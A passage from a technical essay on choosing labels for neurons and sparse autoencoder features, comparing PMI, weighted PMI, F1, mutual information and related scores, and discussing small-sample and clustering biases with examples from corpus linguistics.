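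If some label is perfect, λ hardly matters. In the example with six pictures, where a neuron is active on two dogs and a cat, "pet", "dog" and "cat" each have a PMI of 1 bit, and "pet" and "animal" both have perfect recall. Any λ strictly between 0 and 1 puts "pet" alone in first place, because it is the only label with the top score on both measures. The choice of λ becomes important when no label is perfect, which is probably the usual case for hidden neurons.

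### The same weight in term extraction

People who compile technical vocabularies found an equivalent correction in the 1990s. Daille (1994), in *Study and Implementation of Combined Techniques for Automatic Extraction of Terminology*, searched a 200,000-word French handbook on satellite communication for two-word technical terms. Some of the most frequent terms had low PMI, though they were clearly valid. The French terms for "satellite network" and "space station" scored 2.57 and 1.17 bits, while the term for "radio regulation" scored 8.14. The words "satellite", "network" and "station" occur in many other combinations, so any one combination has a low precision.

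As Role and Nadif (2011), in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, explain, researchers have proposed many variants of PMI to reduce its excessive scores for rare words. Normalised PMI is one. Another, from Daille's doctoral thesis, raises the joint probability to a power k:

PMI^k = log [ p(label, active)^k / (p(label) · p(active)) ]

The joint probability p(label, active) equals recall times p(active). With this and the earlier expression for the base rate, the formula becomes

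PMI^k = (k − 1) log recall + log precision + (k − 2) log p(active)

Dividing PMI^k by k doesn't change the ranking, and gives a weight of 1 − 1/k on log recall and 1/k on log precision, plus a constant for the feature. PMI^k therefore ranks labels exactly as weighted PMI does with λ = 1/k. Ordinary PMI is the case k = 1, and k = 2 weights recall and precision equally. MILAN's λ of 0.2 corresponds to k = 5, which penalizes common labels less than the values linguists commonly use, k = 2 or 3. On the four labels, PMI^k selects "drug dosages" for every whole number k from 2 to 16.

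The match holds only while the feature stays fixed. When a linguist ranks all the word pairs in a text, both words vary from pair to pair, so the last term of PMI^k varies too. A value of k that works well for finding terminology may therefore not be the right one for choosing labels.

### How far this applies to MILAN and CLIP-Dissect

With exact counts, a λ of 0.2 should produce labels that are too general more often than labels that are too narrow. This agrees with Oikarinen and Weng's comparison of CLIP-Dissect with MILAN, which found that MILAN was sometimes very accurate but often too generic. One version labelled a neuron for buses "vehicles". Their judgements were subjective, and they were comparing a rival method with their own, but *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* also lists vague descriptions, such as "similar color patterns", among MILAN's failures.

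However, the low λ may not be the cause. The version of MILAN that produced "vehicles" was trained only on ImageNet networks, and the bus neuron came from a network trained on pictures of places. A captioning model might well produce vague phrases for unfamiliar images at any λ.

The rearrangement above also works for MILAN's probabilities, which concern what people write about neurons. The term that replaces precision is the probability that, when somebody writes a phrase about a neuron, they are describing this neuron rather than another. A broad phrase therefore scores lower only if people use it for many neurons.

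CLIP-Dissect's soft version, with λ = 1, gives no weight to recall, so it should be prone to narrow labels. The labels "zebra" for a stripe neuron and "underwater" for a neuron that probably detects blue fit this, but two examples are weak evidence, and human annotators also made the second mistake. The soft version also compares the neuron with other neurons, not with the inputs that leave it inactive.

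Another reason for caution in applying the algebra to estimated probabilities comes from Li and colleagues, who tested both forms of their score, the penalty on common replies and the weighted average. The two would rank replies identically if the probabilities were exact, but a separate model estimates each probability, and the results differed. On Twitter conversations, the penalty raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with replies that people wrote, from 4.31 to 4.86, and the weighted average raised it to 5.22. On film dialogue, the penalty raised it from 1.28 to 1.74, and the weighted average raised it to 1.44. The two versions also searched for replies in different ways, so estimation error accounts for only part of the gap.

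### Testing scores with labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests of whether a score detects these faults. Each test starts with a neuron, its correct label, and the list of inputs for which the label is true. The missing-labels test simulates a label that is too narrow by deleting each input from the list with probability one half. The extra-labels test simulates a label that is too broad by adding random inputs until the list is about twice as long. A sound score should fall in both tests. After rescaling every score to run from 0 to 1, they counted the neurons for which it fell by more than 0.001.

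They did this in eight settings, which included image classifiers, models that recognise the attributes of birds, and two sizes of the language model GPT-2. In six of the settings the correct label was known, because each unit stood for a class, an attribute or a word. For hidden neurons in the other two, they took the class label with the highest intersection over union as the correct one, which may favour that score slightly. The averages for 9 of the 18 scores, with inputs sampled uniformly, were:

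| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are extra |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Weighted PMI | 95.9% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for calling a label true varies. Only F1, AUPRC, intersection over union, correlation and cosine similarity passed. To pass, a score had to fall on more than 90 percent of neurons in every test. Oikarinen and colleagues consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a score to be reliable.

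The algebra explains the results for recall and precision. Adding inputs to a label can't lower its recall, so recall didn't fall for any neuron in the extra-labels test. Deleting a random half of a label's inputs leaves its precision unchanged on average, so precision goes up about as often as it goes down. Ordinary PMI, computed from counts, differs from log precision only by a constant, so it would do no better than precision.

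Real labels are rarely too narrow in a random way, so the researchers repeated the tests with WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. For neurons that stood for broad categories, they replaced each category with its largest subcategory. Precision fell on 44 percent of the neurons and intersection over union on 92 percent. On the 56 percent where precision did not fall, the largest subcategory's precision was about as high as the correct label's, or higher. A method that chose labels by precision would be wrong more often than this, because it would compare the correct label with all its subcategories, not only the largest. By the averaging argument above, if the subcategories divide up the whole category, one or more of them will always match or exceed the category's precision.

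Weighted PMI's 58.8 percent averages very uneven results. With extra labels, its score fell for between 79 and 100 percent of neurons in five of the eight settings. It fell for none in the other three, which were the output neurons of a place classifier and of both GPT-2 models. In all three, weighted PMI matched recall to two decimal places on both tests, as we would expect if λ was close to zero. Oikarinen and colleagues call weighted PMI a borderline case, which passes with only some settings, and they also attribute its failures to a small λ.

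Weighted PMI should pass with a suitable λ. When activity and labels are both yes-or-no, cosine similarity equals the square root of the product of recall and precision. Its logarithm is half of log recall plus half of log precision, so it ranks a feature's labels exactly as weighted PMI does with λ = 0.5. This match is only approximate for the reported figures, because the cosine similarity in the table used the full range of activations and the weighted PMI summed logarithms over the active inputs, as CLIP-Dissect does.

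### Rare concepts

The researchers attribute the failures mainly to many scores working badly for rare concepts. They calculated this for an ideal neuron that is active exactly when its label is true, on a share γ of all inputs. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which label and activity agree, falls by γ/2 when half of the label's inputs are missing and by γ when their number doubles. For a neuron that is active on 0.1 percent of inputs, these falls are 0.0005 and 0.001. Almost all of the score comes from inputs where the label is false and the neuron is inactive, and changing the label barely affects those. F1 excludes these inputs, and it falls by one third in both tests however small γ is. Intersection over union falls by one half.

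Sparse autoencoder features are rare by design, which is a strong reason not to judge their labels by accuracy. But rarity doesn't explain the results for weighted PMI. In simulations with ideal neurons, extra labels lowered weighted PMI by 0.029 and missing labels lowered it by 0.36 at every frequency tested, from about one input in two to one in 10,000. Weighted PMI also passed both tests on the final-layer neurons of an ImageNet classifier, although most of those neurons represent classes that each cover only 0.1 percent of the pictures.

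### Candidate sets in which one label contains another

A better explanation comes from the test in which Oikarinen and colleagues pooled all neuron-label pairs. Correlation averaged 0.88, weighted PMI and precision both averaged 0.80, and recall averaged only 0.67.

Two of the ten settings in this test used the same ImageNet classifier and human labels. One used the 1,000 classes as both neurons and candidate labels. The other also included 400 broader categories that contain those classes, again as both neurons and candidate labels.

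| Score | 1,000 classes only | With 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.08 |
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.86 |
| Weighted PMI | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| F1 | 0.999 | 0.88 |
| Correlation | 1.000 | 0.94 |

With only the 1,000 classes as candidates, even recall is nearly perfect at choosing the correct label. Each picture has one class, so no candidate is broader or narrower than the correct one. When broader categories are added, recall almost always fails, because a neuron for one class has just as high a recall with every category that contains that class.

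Tests on final-layer neurons therefore give little information about the bias unless the candidates include labels of different breadth. This applies to the 95 percent accuracy of CLIP-Dissect's soft score, because the only candidates in that test were the 1,000 class names.

The same fact may explain why weighted PMI failed completely in three of the eight settings. The researchers chose each score's parameters by its performance on a small validation sample of neurons. If no candidate label contains another, a λ near zero performs as well as any other value, so validation gives no reason to avoid it. All three failures were in settings of this kind, where the labels were separate classes of places or separate words. On the ImageNet classifier, weighted PMI fell for 99.7 percent of neurons when the broader categories were included, but for none in a separate run with only the 1,000 class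 neurons. Anyone who tunes λ on final-layer neurons, as Oikarinen and Weng did for the 28-image version of CLIP-Dissect, could have the same problem.

Correlation probably leads for another reason. It uses the full range of activations, while precision, recall and F1 depend on a threshold, and Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that no single threshold suits every neuron. They prefer correlation to cosine similarity because cosine similarity depends on a neuron's average activation. When they added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons, which doesn't change what the neurons respond to, cosine similarity's result dropped almost to zero, while the results for every other score stayed the same.

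### When a narrow label is the right one

One could reply that users want specific labels, so a bias towards narrow ones does little harm. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* explicitly aims for specific labels. Its opening example is a neuron that is active on grass near animals but not on other grass, so "grass near animals" is a better label for it than "grass".

But the narrower label is better in this case because the neuron is narrow. Moving from "grass" to "grass near animals" raises precision without lowering recall, so the narrower label scores higher at every λ above zero, including values that weight recall heavily. "Insulin dosages" is also more specific than "drug dosages", but it gains precision by leaving out most of the feature's activity. PMI doesn't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't measure how much of the feature's activity a label misses.

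The preference for specific wording also comes from tasks where coverage matters less. A caption has to suit only one picture and a reply only one message, so "Twenty-five" is a better reply than "I don't know" even though it answers very few questions. But a feature's label has to summarise all the inputs on which the feature is active, and there may be thousands of them.

A narrow label with low recall is still useful to someone who only needs to know what will activate the feature. A researcher writing test sentences for the example feature would do better with sentences about insulin doses, since nine in ten will activate it, compared with two in three for drug doses in general. PMI ranks labels correctly for this purpose, at least among labels with enough examples to trust.

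Ranking by PMI is wrong for someone who sees that the feature is active and wants to know what the text is about. "Insulin dosages" would be the wrong answer 91 percent of the time. Several narrow labels could together give a good answer if they covered most of the activity, with one for insulin, another for painkillers, and so on. Taking the five labels with the highest PMI wouldn't guarantee this, because all five might describe insulin. The method would have to choose each new label to fit the active inputs not covered by earlier labels, and report how many inputs remained uncovered at the end.

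The bias is reversed when somebody starts from a label and looks for a matching feature. The label's base rate is then fixed and p(active) varies, so PMI ranks features by recall and ignores precision. The top result for "drug dosages" could be a feature that is active on only 5 of the 1,200 excerpts about drug dosages and on nothing else. Its PMI would be 9.70 bits, higher than the 9.38 bits of the feature in the example, but anyone who used it to find such excerpts would miss the other 1,195.

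## Why rare labels win in small samples

PMI would favor "insulin dosages" however much data we had, but the surname ranked first because the feature happened to be active on the only excerpt that contained it, making its estimated precision 1. This second bias comes from estimating precision with too few examples, so it is worst for the rarest labels.

### One success in one trial

A 95 percent confidence interval is the usual way to express the uncertainty of a proportion. It is a range computed so that it contains the true value in at least 95 percent of repeated samples. The intervals for the four labels differ greatly in width.

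| Label | Active / true | Estimated precision | 95% interval | Interval for PMI, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, a surname | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.025 to 1 | 4.64 to 9.97 |
| C, "insulin dosages" | 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 9.69 to 9.89 |
| A, "drug dosages" | 800 of 1,200 | 0.67 | 0.64 to 0.69 | 9.32 to 9.44 |
| B, "medicine" | 950 of 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.045 to 0.051 | 5.48 to 5.66 |

The surname's interval begins at 0.025 because a label with that precision would still have a 1 in 40 chance of succeeding in its only trial. In bits, the interval runs from below the score of "medicine", the worst of the four by PMI, to the highest score any label can get for this feature. PMI does not reflect this uncertainty, since one success in one trial and 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials both score 9.97 bits.

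### Five perfect scores by chance

A label that is true on only one input can only have an estimated precision of 0 or 1. If the surname has nothing to do with the feature, its true precision is 0.001, the share of all excerpts on which the feature is active, and its true PMI is zero. Its estimated precision is then 0 with probability 0.999 and 1 with probability 0.001. The average estimate over many such labels is right, because many slight underestimates balance a few large overestimates. But a labelling method keeps only the label with the highest score, which will be one of the large overestimates.

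Suppose the candidate set contains 5,000 unrelated labels that are each true of a single excerpt. About five of them will be true of an active excerpt by chance, and each of those five will score 9.97 bits. The probability that none will is below 1 percent. Without a safeguard, the method will therefore almost always choose a coincidental label for this feature or, at best, a label that ties with a coincidental one. With about 700 such labels, at least one is more likely than not to get a perfect score by chance.

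The same coincidence can also affect many features. If 80 features are active on the excerpt that contains the surname, the surname gets the highest possible PMI for all 80.

A second occurrence of a label makes a large difference, at least if the excerpts are independent. If an unrelated label is true on two excerpts, the feature has only a one-in-a-million chance of being active on both. If the feature is active on just one, the label's PMI is 8.97 bits, lower than that of "drug dosages".

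### Moore's calculation for words seen once

Moore, in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events* (2004), calculated how far to trust a single co-occurrence. He was trying to find which words translate which, using 500,000 English sentences from Canadian parliamentary proceedings, each matched with its French translation.

Suppose an English word and a French word each occur only once in a corpus of 500,000 sentence pairs, and both occur in the same pair. The p-value is the probability of seeing at least this many joint occurrences if the words were unrelated, which here is one in 500,000, or 0.000002. Because this calculation assumes the words are unrelated, it does not mean that the association is 99.9998 percent certain.

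That conclusion would be wrong, because nobody picked this pair in advance. The corpus has 17,379 English words and 22,512 French words that occur once, which makes 391,236,048 possible pairs. At a probability of 0.000002 each, about 782 of these pairs should coincide by chance. Moore observed 19,312, so chance accounts for about 4 percent of them, which is 20,000 times the 0.0002 percent that the p-value seemed to imply. Random variation hardly affects this estimate, since Moore calculated a 99 percent probability that chance produced no more than 848 of the pairs.

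If Moore had observed only 800 pairs, each would have had the same p-value of 0.000002, and nearly all of them would have been coincidences. We can't distinguish these two situations from the p-value of a single pair. We also have to know how many candidates there were and how many of them succeeded.

About 96 percent of these pairs were not due to chance, so the result is also evidence against distrusting everything seen only once. This is partly because a French sentence translates its English partner, so it usually contains the counterpart of a rare English word. A list of candidate labels, however, may contain few or no good labels for a given feature.

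A pair that is not due to chance may still not be a translation. There are more pairs than English words available to form them, so at least 1,933 pairs share their English word with another pair. A sentence on an unusual subject tends to contain several rare words, and each of them pairs with every rare word in the translation. Many of these pairs are related in subject but are not translations.

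Moore's calculation applies directly to labels. In the example, chance produces about five perfect scores among 5,000 one-off labels. If six labels have perfect scores, most of them are probably coincidences. If 120 do, the noise is again about 4 percent, and the others may be rare drug names that each appear once, in a passage about doses. The method works for any score. The estimated noise is the number of candidates expected to pass a threshold by chance, divided by the number that do pass. When Moore applied the method to the log-likelihood ratio, the estimated noise fell from 62 percent at the lowest threshold to below 1 percent at the higher ones.

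A label chosen with little noise can still be a poor one. A drug name that appears once may really be related to the feature, but its recall is still 0.001.

### Ordinary words are rare events

Excluding obscure words from the candidate set would not help much, because most familiar words are also rare. In *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, Dunning (1993) randomly sampled words that occurred one to four times in half a million words of Reuters news. The sample included "winter", "meat", "tall", "headache" and "landscape", and the only obscure word was "poi", a Hawaiian dish. Words rarer than one in 50,000 made up 20 to 30 percent of typical news reports and included nearly all the technical terms. Most distinct words were also rare in Moore's larger corpus, where 33 percent of the 52,921 distinct English words occurred once and 61 percent occurred five times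 or fewer.

Dunning mainly objected to significance tests that approximate the distribution of a count by a normal distribution, or bell curve. The approximation works well for common words but badly for rare ones. If we expect a word to occur 0.1 times in a passage of 100 words, the true probability of seeing it at least once is 0.095. The corresponding bell curve has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a count of one lies almost three standard deviations above the mean, and the curve gives a probability of 0.0022. If we expect only 0.01 occurrences, the true probability is about 0.01, while the curve gives about 3 × 10⁻²³. Because counts are whole numbers, even one occurrence of a rare word is many times its expected count, and the approximation greatly underestimates the probability of this happening.

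Dunning showed the effect in a text of 31,777 words from the Union Bank of Switzerland. The chi-squared test, which relies on the normal approximation, gave 18 pairs of adjacent words the same top score, and 17 of them occurred only once. They included "window frames" and "wood pulp", but also "maturity hovered", "instance 280" and "sees posibilities" [sic]. Of the 2,693 pairs in the analysis, only 11 were common enough for the test to apply, and all 11 contained "the".

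PMI would do no better on this text, even though it doesn't use the normal approximation. Two words that each occur once, side by side, have the maximum PMI of log₂ 31,777, or 15.0 bits. "Mineral water" occurred ten times, and "mineral" never appeared without "water", yet the pair ranks well below "maturity hovered". Its PMI is only 11.3 bits because "water" also occurred three times elsewhere.

In the later blog post *Surprise and Coincidence* and the discussion below it, Dunning (2008) distinguishes measures of association from measures of anomaly. A measure of association estimates how strong a link is, while a measure of anomaly also grows with the number of observations that support the link. Dunning warns that mutual information, a measure of association, can be large when the link is only a coincidence.

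Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, explains Dunning's point by imagining a corpus ten times the size. It would contain roughly ten times as many words seen once or twice, most of them absent from the original corpus. The rare words in the original corpus are the ones that happened to turn up, so dividing their counts by the size of that corpus overstates how common they are.

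In PMI this error doesn't cancel. Suppose the surname's true base rate is one in a million and it is unrelated to the feature, so the two should coincide once in a billion excerpts. If they coincide once in a sample of a million, the estimated joint probability is a thousand times too high, while the estimated base rate happens to be correct.

More data therefore solves the problem only if the candidate set stays the same. In ten million excerpts, the surname would occur about ten times, and the other nine occurrences would probably show that the match was a coincidence. But if the method takes its candidates from the text, the larger sample also adds thousands of new labels with a count of one. Some will coincide with the feature's activity and again score 9.97 bits.

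### Small exemplar sets

Sparse autoencoder features are rarely active, which limits the evidence about any one of them. A feature active on 0.1 percent of inputs is active on about ten inputs in a sample of 10,000. Exemplar sets reduce the evidence further, and MILAN's contain only 15 images.

A hypothetical neuron responds to dogs. The label "dog" is true on 1 percent of the reference images and 80 percent of the exemplar set, which gives it a PMI of 6.3 bits. The candidate set also contains 20,000 unrelated labels, each true on one image in 10,000. In this simplified example, the base rates are known exactly, so the only errors are in recall.

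| Images in the exemplar set | PMI of "dog" | PMI of a rare label with one chance hit | Unrelated labels expected to outrank "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 30 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0 |

With 15 images, a label that is true on one of them has an estimated recall of 1/15, which is 667 times its base rate. It scores three bits higher than "dog", although "dog" is true on 12 of the images. A set of 100 images is worse in one respect, because each rare label has more chances to be true on an image, and one such image is still just enough to outrank "dog". With 1,000 images, a rare label would need to be true on more than eight to outrank "dog", which practically never happens by chance.

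A smaller λ protects against these errors. With 15 images, the rare label wins only if λ is above about 0.54, so "dog" would win at MILAN's value of 0.2. The rare label would win at 0.6, although the same value gave the right label with the exact counts over a million excerpts. The best λ therefore depends on the sample size as well as on how the user wants to balance precision and recall.

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect estimate how well a label suits the images as a group, rather than counting hits, so a word that fits only one image is unlikely to score highly. But these estimates also contain errors, so choosing the highest score among 20,000 words still favours words whose scores are too high by chance.

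### Ninety hits from three documents

The calculations so far treat every excerpt as an independent draw from the reference data. But excerpts come from documents, and those from the same document tend to share a subject and repeat the same words.

Suppose a clinical report of 20 excerpts is about drug doses throughout, and its author's surname appears at the top of every page. The feature is active on all 20 excerpts, and the surname appears in all 20. If the excerpts were independent draws, the probability of this happening by chance would be 10⁻⁶⁰. But the 20 matches come from a single coincidence, that this author wrote this report. The surname has perfect precision with 20 supporting examples, and so does any other word that appears on every page of the report and nowhere else.

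"Insulin dosages" could have a milder version of this problem. If its 90 hits come from three documents and its 10 misses from a fourth, the evidence may be closer to three successes in four trials than to 90 in 100. The 95 percent interval for its precision would then run from 0.19 to 0.99 instead of from 0.82 to 0.95, and we could not say whether it is more precise than "drug dosages". This is the extreme case, in which the excerpts from each document are either all hits or all misses. For the cases in between, survey statisticians count n observations in equal groups of m as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation within a group. By this formula, 100 excerpts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than eight independent excerpts.

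Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, give an example from 409 works of British fiction. The name "Matilda" occurs 577 times, and male authors use it almost three times as often per million words as female authors do. The chi-squared and log-likelihood ratio tests, which treat each word as an independent draw, both give a p-value below 0.0001. But the name occurs in only five of the works, and 408 of the occurrences are in one book by a man. Four tests that allow for this clustering give p-values between 0.19 and 0.78.

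Linguists call the evenness of a word's spread its dispersion. Lijffijt and colleagues measure it with a formula that Stefan Gries proposed. For each text, the formula takes the absolute difference between the text's share of the word's occurrences and its share of the corpus, then halves the sum of these differences. The result is 0 for a perfectly even spread and close to 1 for a word confined to a short text. If the 409 books were equally long, "Matilda" would score about 0.99. The formula would also identify the surname in the clinical report, which occurs fairly often but in only one document.

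Clustering affects common words too. Kilgarriff randomly divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves. For each word, he calculated how much the difference in its frequency between the halves would contribute to a chi-squared test. If individual words had been assigned to the halves at random, this contribution would average 0.5. It averaged 18.8 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for the rarest group, which contained words such as "chandelier".

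Dunning objects that the calculated probabilities are wrong when counts are small. Kilgarriff's separate objection is to the assumption that words occur independently, and it matters most when counts are large. He argues that with enough data, almost any two things will show a significant association, even purchases of cat food and shoe polish in a billion supermarket trips. A statistically significant link between a common label and a feature is therefore weak evidence that the label describes the feature.

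Kilgarriff concludes that significance tests are rarely useful for finding associations in large corpora. In a mailing-list reply to this argument, Gries (2010, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*) cites a rebuttal showing that p-values sometimes work exactly as intended when corrected for the number of tests.

An experiment by Lijffijt and colleagues suggests that the main difficulty is the choice of independent unit. They took the first 2,000 words of each work of fiction, randomly assigned 200 texts to each of two groups, and repeated this 500 times. The groups differed only by chance, so a sound test should give a p-value below 0.1 in about 10 percent of the repetitions, below 0.01 in about 1 percent, and so on. Among 3,302 words with at least 50 occurrences, the log-likelihood ratio test clearly departed from this pattern for 65 percent and the chi-squared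 test for 58 percent. Two tests that treat whole texts as the independent units did so for only 3.6 percent.

Kilgarriff is right that words are not independent draws, but significance tests can work well if they count texts rather than individual words. Correcting for the number of tests is not enough, because the error depends on each word's dispersion as well as its frequency. Applying a stricter threshold to every word leaves their ranking unchanged, whereas a test that allows for clustering changes it.

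### Why the winning score is too high

Choosing the label with the highest estimated score inflates that estimate, even when every candidate is reasonably good. Suppose 1,000 labels all have a true precision of 0.5, and each is true on 20 independent inputs. The best estimated precision will probably reach 0.85, or 17 hits out of 20. On another 20 such inputs, the same label would average 10 hits, so its PMI was overestimated by about 0.8 bits. If each label were true on 2,000 inputs, the best estimate would be about 0.54 and the inflation about 0.1 bits.

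The inflation grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of examples for each. Rare labels therefore beat common ones more often than they should. If we add one common label with a true precision of 0.7 and 2,000 examples, about 21 of the rare labels will still score higher, though all of them have lower true precision.

This affects every later use of the winning score. For example, if researchers average the winning scores to measure how interpretable a network's neurons are, a longer list of candidate labels or a smaller sample will tend to raise the average even if the network hasn't changed.

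To find out how good a label is, we have to test it on data that wasn't used to choose it. For the surname, this could be a second million excerpts. If its base rate is one in a million, there is a 37 percent chance that it won't occur in them. Without new examples we can't estimate a label's precision, so we should count the label as unsupported rather than reuse its old score. If the surname does occur once, the feature will almost certainly be inactive there.

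The new data have to come from different documents. A random split would put about ten excerpts of the clinical report in each half, and the author's surname would get a perfect score in both. The test data also lose their value if researchers use them repeatedly to choose between labels, because the best result will then be inflated in the same way as before.

*Words and Echoes* (Baroni and Evert, 2007) shows that a model's fit to its training data can be a very misleading guide to how well it predicts new data. The study compared three statistical models that predict how many distinct words a larger sample of text will contain. The models were trained on a million words at a time from English, German and Italian corpora, then tested on three million other words. The better a model fitted its training data, the worse its predictions were, with a correlation stronger than −0.8. The simplest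 model made the best predictions, even though it had the worst fit.

Baroni and Evert attribute much of this to clustering, since the two more complex models predicted English text far better after its words had been shuffled. One cause of clustering is that rare words tend to repeat within a document. "Chondritic", for example, occurs four times in the British National Corpus, always in the same scientific text. Baroni and Evert argue that such a word should count as one occurrence.

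Testing on new data removes the effect of luck but not PMI's bias towards narrow labels, so PMI would again rank "insulin dosages" above "drug dosages". A different score is better for the test, ideally one that also accounts for recall, such as F1, which gives "drug dosages" 0.73 and "insulin dosages" 0.16.

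## Average mutual information and its preference for frequent labels

"Mutual information" can refer to two quantities. Church and Hanks, and many linguists after them, used the term for the pointwise score, which is computed only for the case where the label is true and the feature is active. In information theory, it usually means the average of the pointwise scores over every combination of label and feature values, weighted by how often each combination occurs. A paper that selects labels by "mutual information" could be using either quantity, and the two rank labels very differently.

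### The average over four cells

For a label that is true or false and a feature that is active or inactive, the average has four terms, one for each cell of the table:

I(label; activity) = Σ p(l, a) · log [ p(l, a) / (p(l) · p(a)) ]

Here l is true or false, and a is active or inactive. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The terms for "drug dosages" are below, with counts in place of probabilities.

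| Cell | Observed | Expected | Observed × ln(observed / expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, active | 800 | 1.2 | 5,202 |
| True, not active | 400 | 1,198.8 | −439 |
| False, active | 200 | 998.8 | −322 |
| False, not active | 998,600 | 997,801.2 | 799 |

The terms add up to 5,240. Dividing this sum by the million excerpts gives an average mutual information of 0.00524 nats. Doubling the sum gives the log-likelihood ratio, G², of 10,480.

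Moore shows why the two are so closely related. Imagine predicting, one excerpt at a time, whether the feature will be active. Without the label, the best we can do is give "active" a probability of 0.001 every time. With the label, we can give it 0.67 where the text concerns drug dosages and 0.0002 elsewhere. Each method assigns a probability to the whole sequence of a million outcomes, and G² is twice the logarithm of the ratio between these two probabilities. The logarithm turns the long product into a sum, and outcomes in the same cell contribute equal terms. What remains is each cell's count times a logarithm, so

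G² = 2N × average mutual information in nats

for N observations. Moore discovered this independently and then learned that it dated from 1959, although it was almost unknown among people who applied statistics to language.

### Why "medicine" now beats "insulin dosages"

All four labels have the same N, so G² and average mutual information rank them in the same order. The last column below divides the average mutual information by 0.0079 nats, the uncertainty about the feature's activity before we see the label, which a perfect label would remove entirely.

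| Label | True and active | PMI in bits | G² | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "drug dosages" | 800 | 9.38 | 10,480 | 66% |
| B, "medicine" | 950 | 5.57 | 7,083 | 45% |
| C, "insulin dosages" | 90 | 9.81 | 1,187 | 7.5% |
| D, a surname | 1 | 9.97 | 13.8 | 0.1% |

Under average mutual information, the label a careful reader would choose ranks first and the surname ranks last, far behind the others. But "medicine" scores six times as high as "insulin dosages", even though PMI ranked "insulin dosages" well above "medicine".

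Average mutual information favors frequent labels because it weights the PMI of each cell by the cell's count. For a rare feature, the contributions of the three cells outside the top left nearly cancel, so G² is close to twice the number of hits times the PMI in nats. The PMI of "insulin dosages" is 1.8 times that of "medicine", but "medicine" has more than ten times as many hits. For a given feature, the number of hits is proportional to recall, so average mutual information ranks labels roughly by recall times PMI.

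This product penalises a label much less for being too broad than for being too narrow. Suppose one label is true on exactly half of the feature's 1,000 active excerpts and nowhere else, and another is true on all 1,000 and on 26,000 others. Predicting activity from the narrow label would produce 500 mistakes, and from the broad label 26,000, yet the broad label has the slightly higher G², 7,260 against 7,214. Each of the narrow label's 500 hits contributes 9.97 bits. The broad label raises the probability of activity from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 27, so each of its hits contributes only 5.2 bits, but it has twice as many hits.

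The preference is stronger for rarer features. If a feature is active on one input in a million, a label that covers all of its activity but is true on 800 times as many inputs still outranks one that covers only half of the activity. However, a label that is exactly right has the highest average mutual information, so the preference matters only when the candidate set has no such label.

Average mutual information is also the same for a label and its opposite. "Not about drug dosages" also has a G² of 10,480, because swapping true and false only rearranges the four cells. A labelling method that uses the average therefore has to check that the observed number of hits exceeds the expected number.

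### Larger samples give larger scores

With ten million excerpts and the same proportions, the average mutual information of "drug dosages" would still be 0.00524 nats, but its G² would be about 104,800. Moore therefore recommends average mutual information for comparing results from corpora of different sizes. G² instead measures how much evidence there is that the label and activity are related at all, which increases with more data.

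The two questions can have different answers for very common labels. Suppose the label "contains the word 'the'" is true of 90 percent of all excerpts and 92 percent of the active ones. Its PMI is 0.03 bits, so it carries almost no information about the feature. In a million excerpts its G² is 4.7, just above the usual threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5 percent level. In ten million it is 47, and a value that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion times.

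Even the surname's G² of 13.8 is far above the threshold. The usual approximation gives a p-value of 0.0002, although the exact probability that the surname's only excerpt is an active one is 0.001. G² ranks the surname last among these candidates, but a method that accepted every label above a fixed threshold would keep it.

### Separating association from frequency

Many linguists regard this dependence on frequency as a flaw. Gries argues in *What do (some of) our association measures measure (most)?* that some of the most widely used measures capture "a lot of frequency and a little association". He recommends the log odds ratio, with frequency reported separately. The odds ratio divides the odds that the feature is active where the label is true by the odds where it is false. It is 9,986 for "drug dosages", 9,880 for "insulin dosages" and 977 for "medicine", but infinite for the surname,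 which was never true on an inactive excerpt. Removing frequency from the score lets coincidental labels rank highly again, so frequency must be reported separately.

Another option is to divide the average mutual information by a measure of how much uncertainty there was to remove. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) does this to group features of a sparse autoencoder that fire on the same samples. For each pair of features, it divides the four-cell average by the square root of the product of their entropies, which measure how uncertain each feature is. It then links the top 1 percent of pairs and finds 814 clusters of at least four features.

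The same formula, applied to a label and a feature instead of two features, gives 0.61 for "drug dosages", 0.21 for "insulin dosages", 0.13 for "medicine" and 0.02 for the surname. Intersection over union gave the same order. "Medicine" drops because a label that is true on 2 percent of excerpts has a high entropy, and most of that entropy is unrelated to the feature.

### The upward bias of the estimate

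Average mutual information is zero if label and activity are unrelated, and it can never be negative. In a finite sample, however, the observed counts almost never match the expected ones exactly, so the estimate for an unrelated label is nearly always above zero. For a table with r rows and c columns, the estimate is too high on average by about

(r − 1)(c − 1) / (2N) nats

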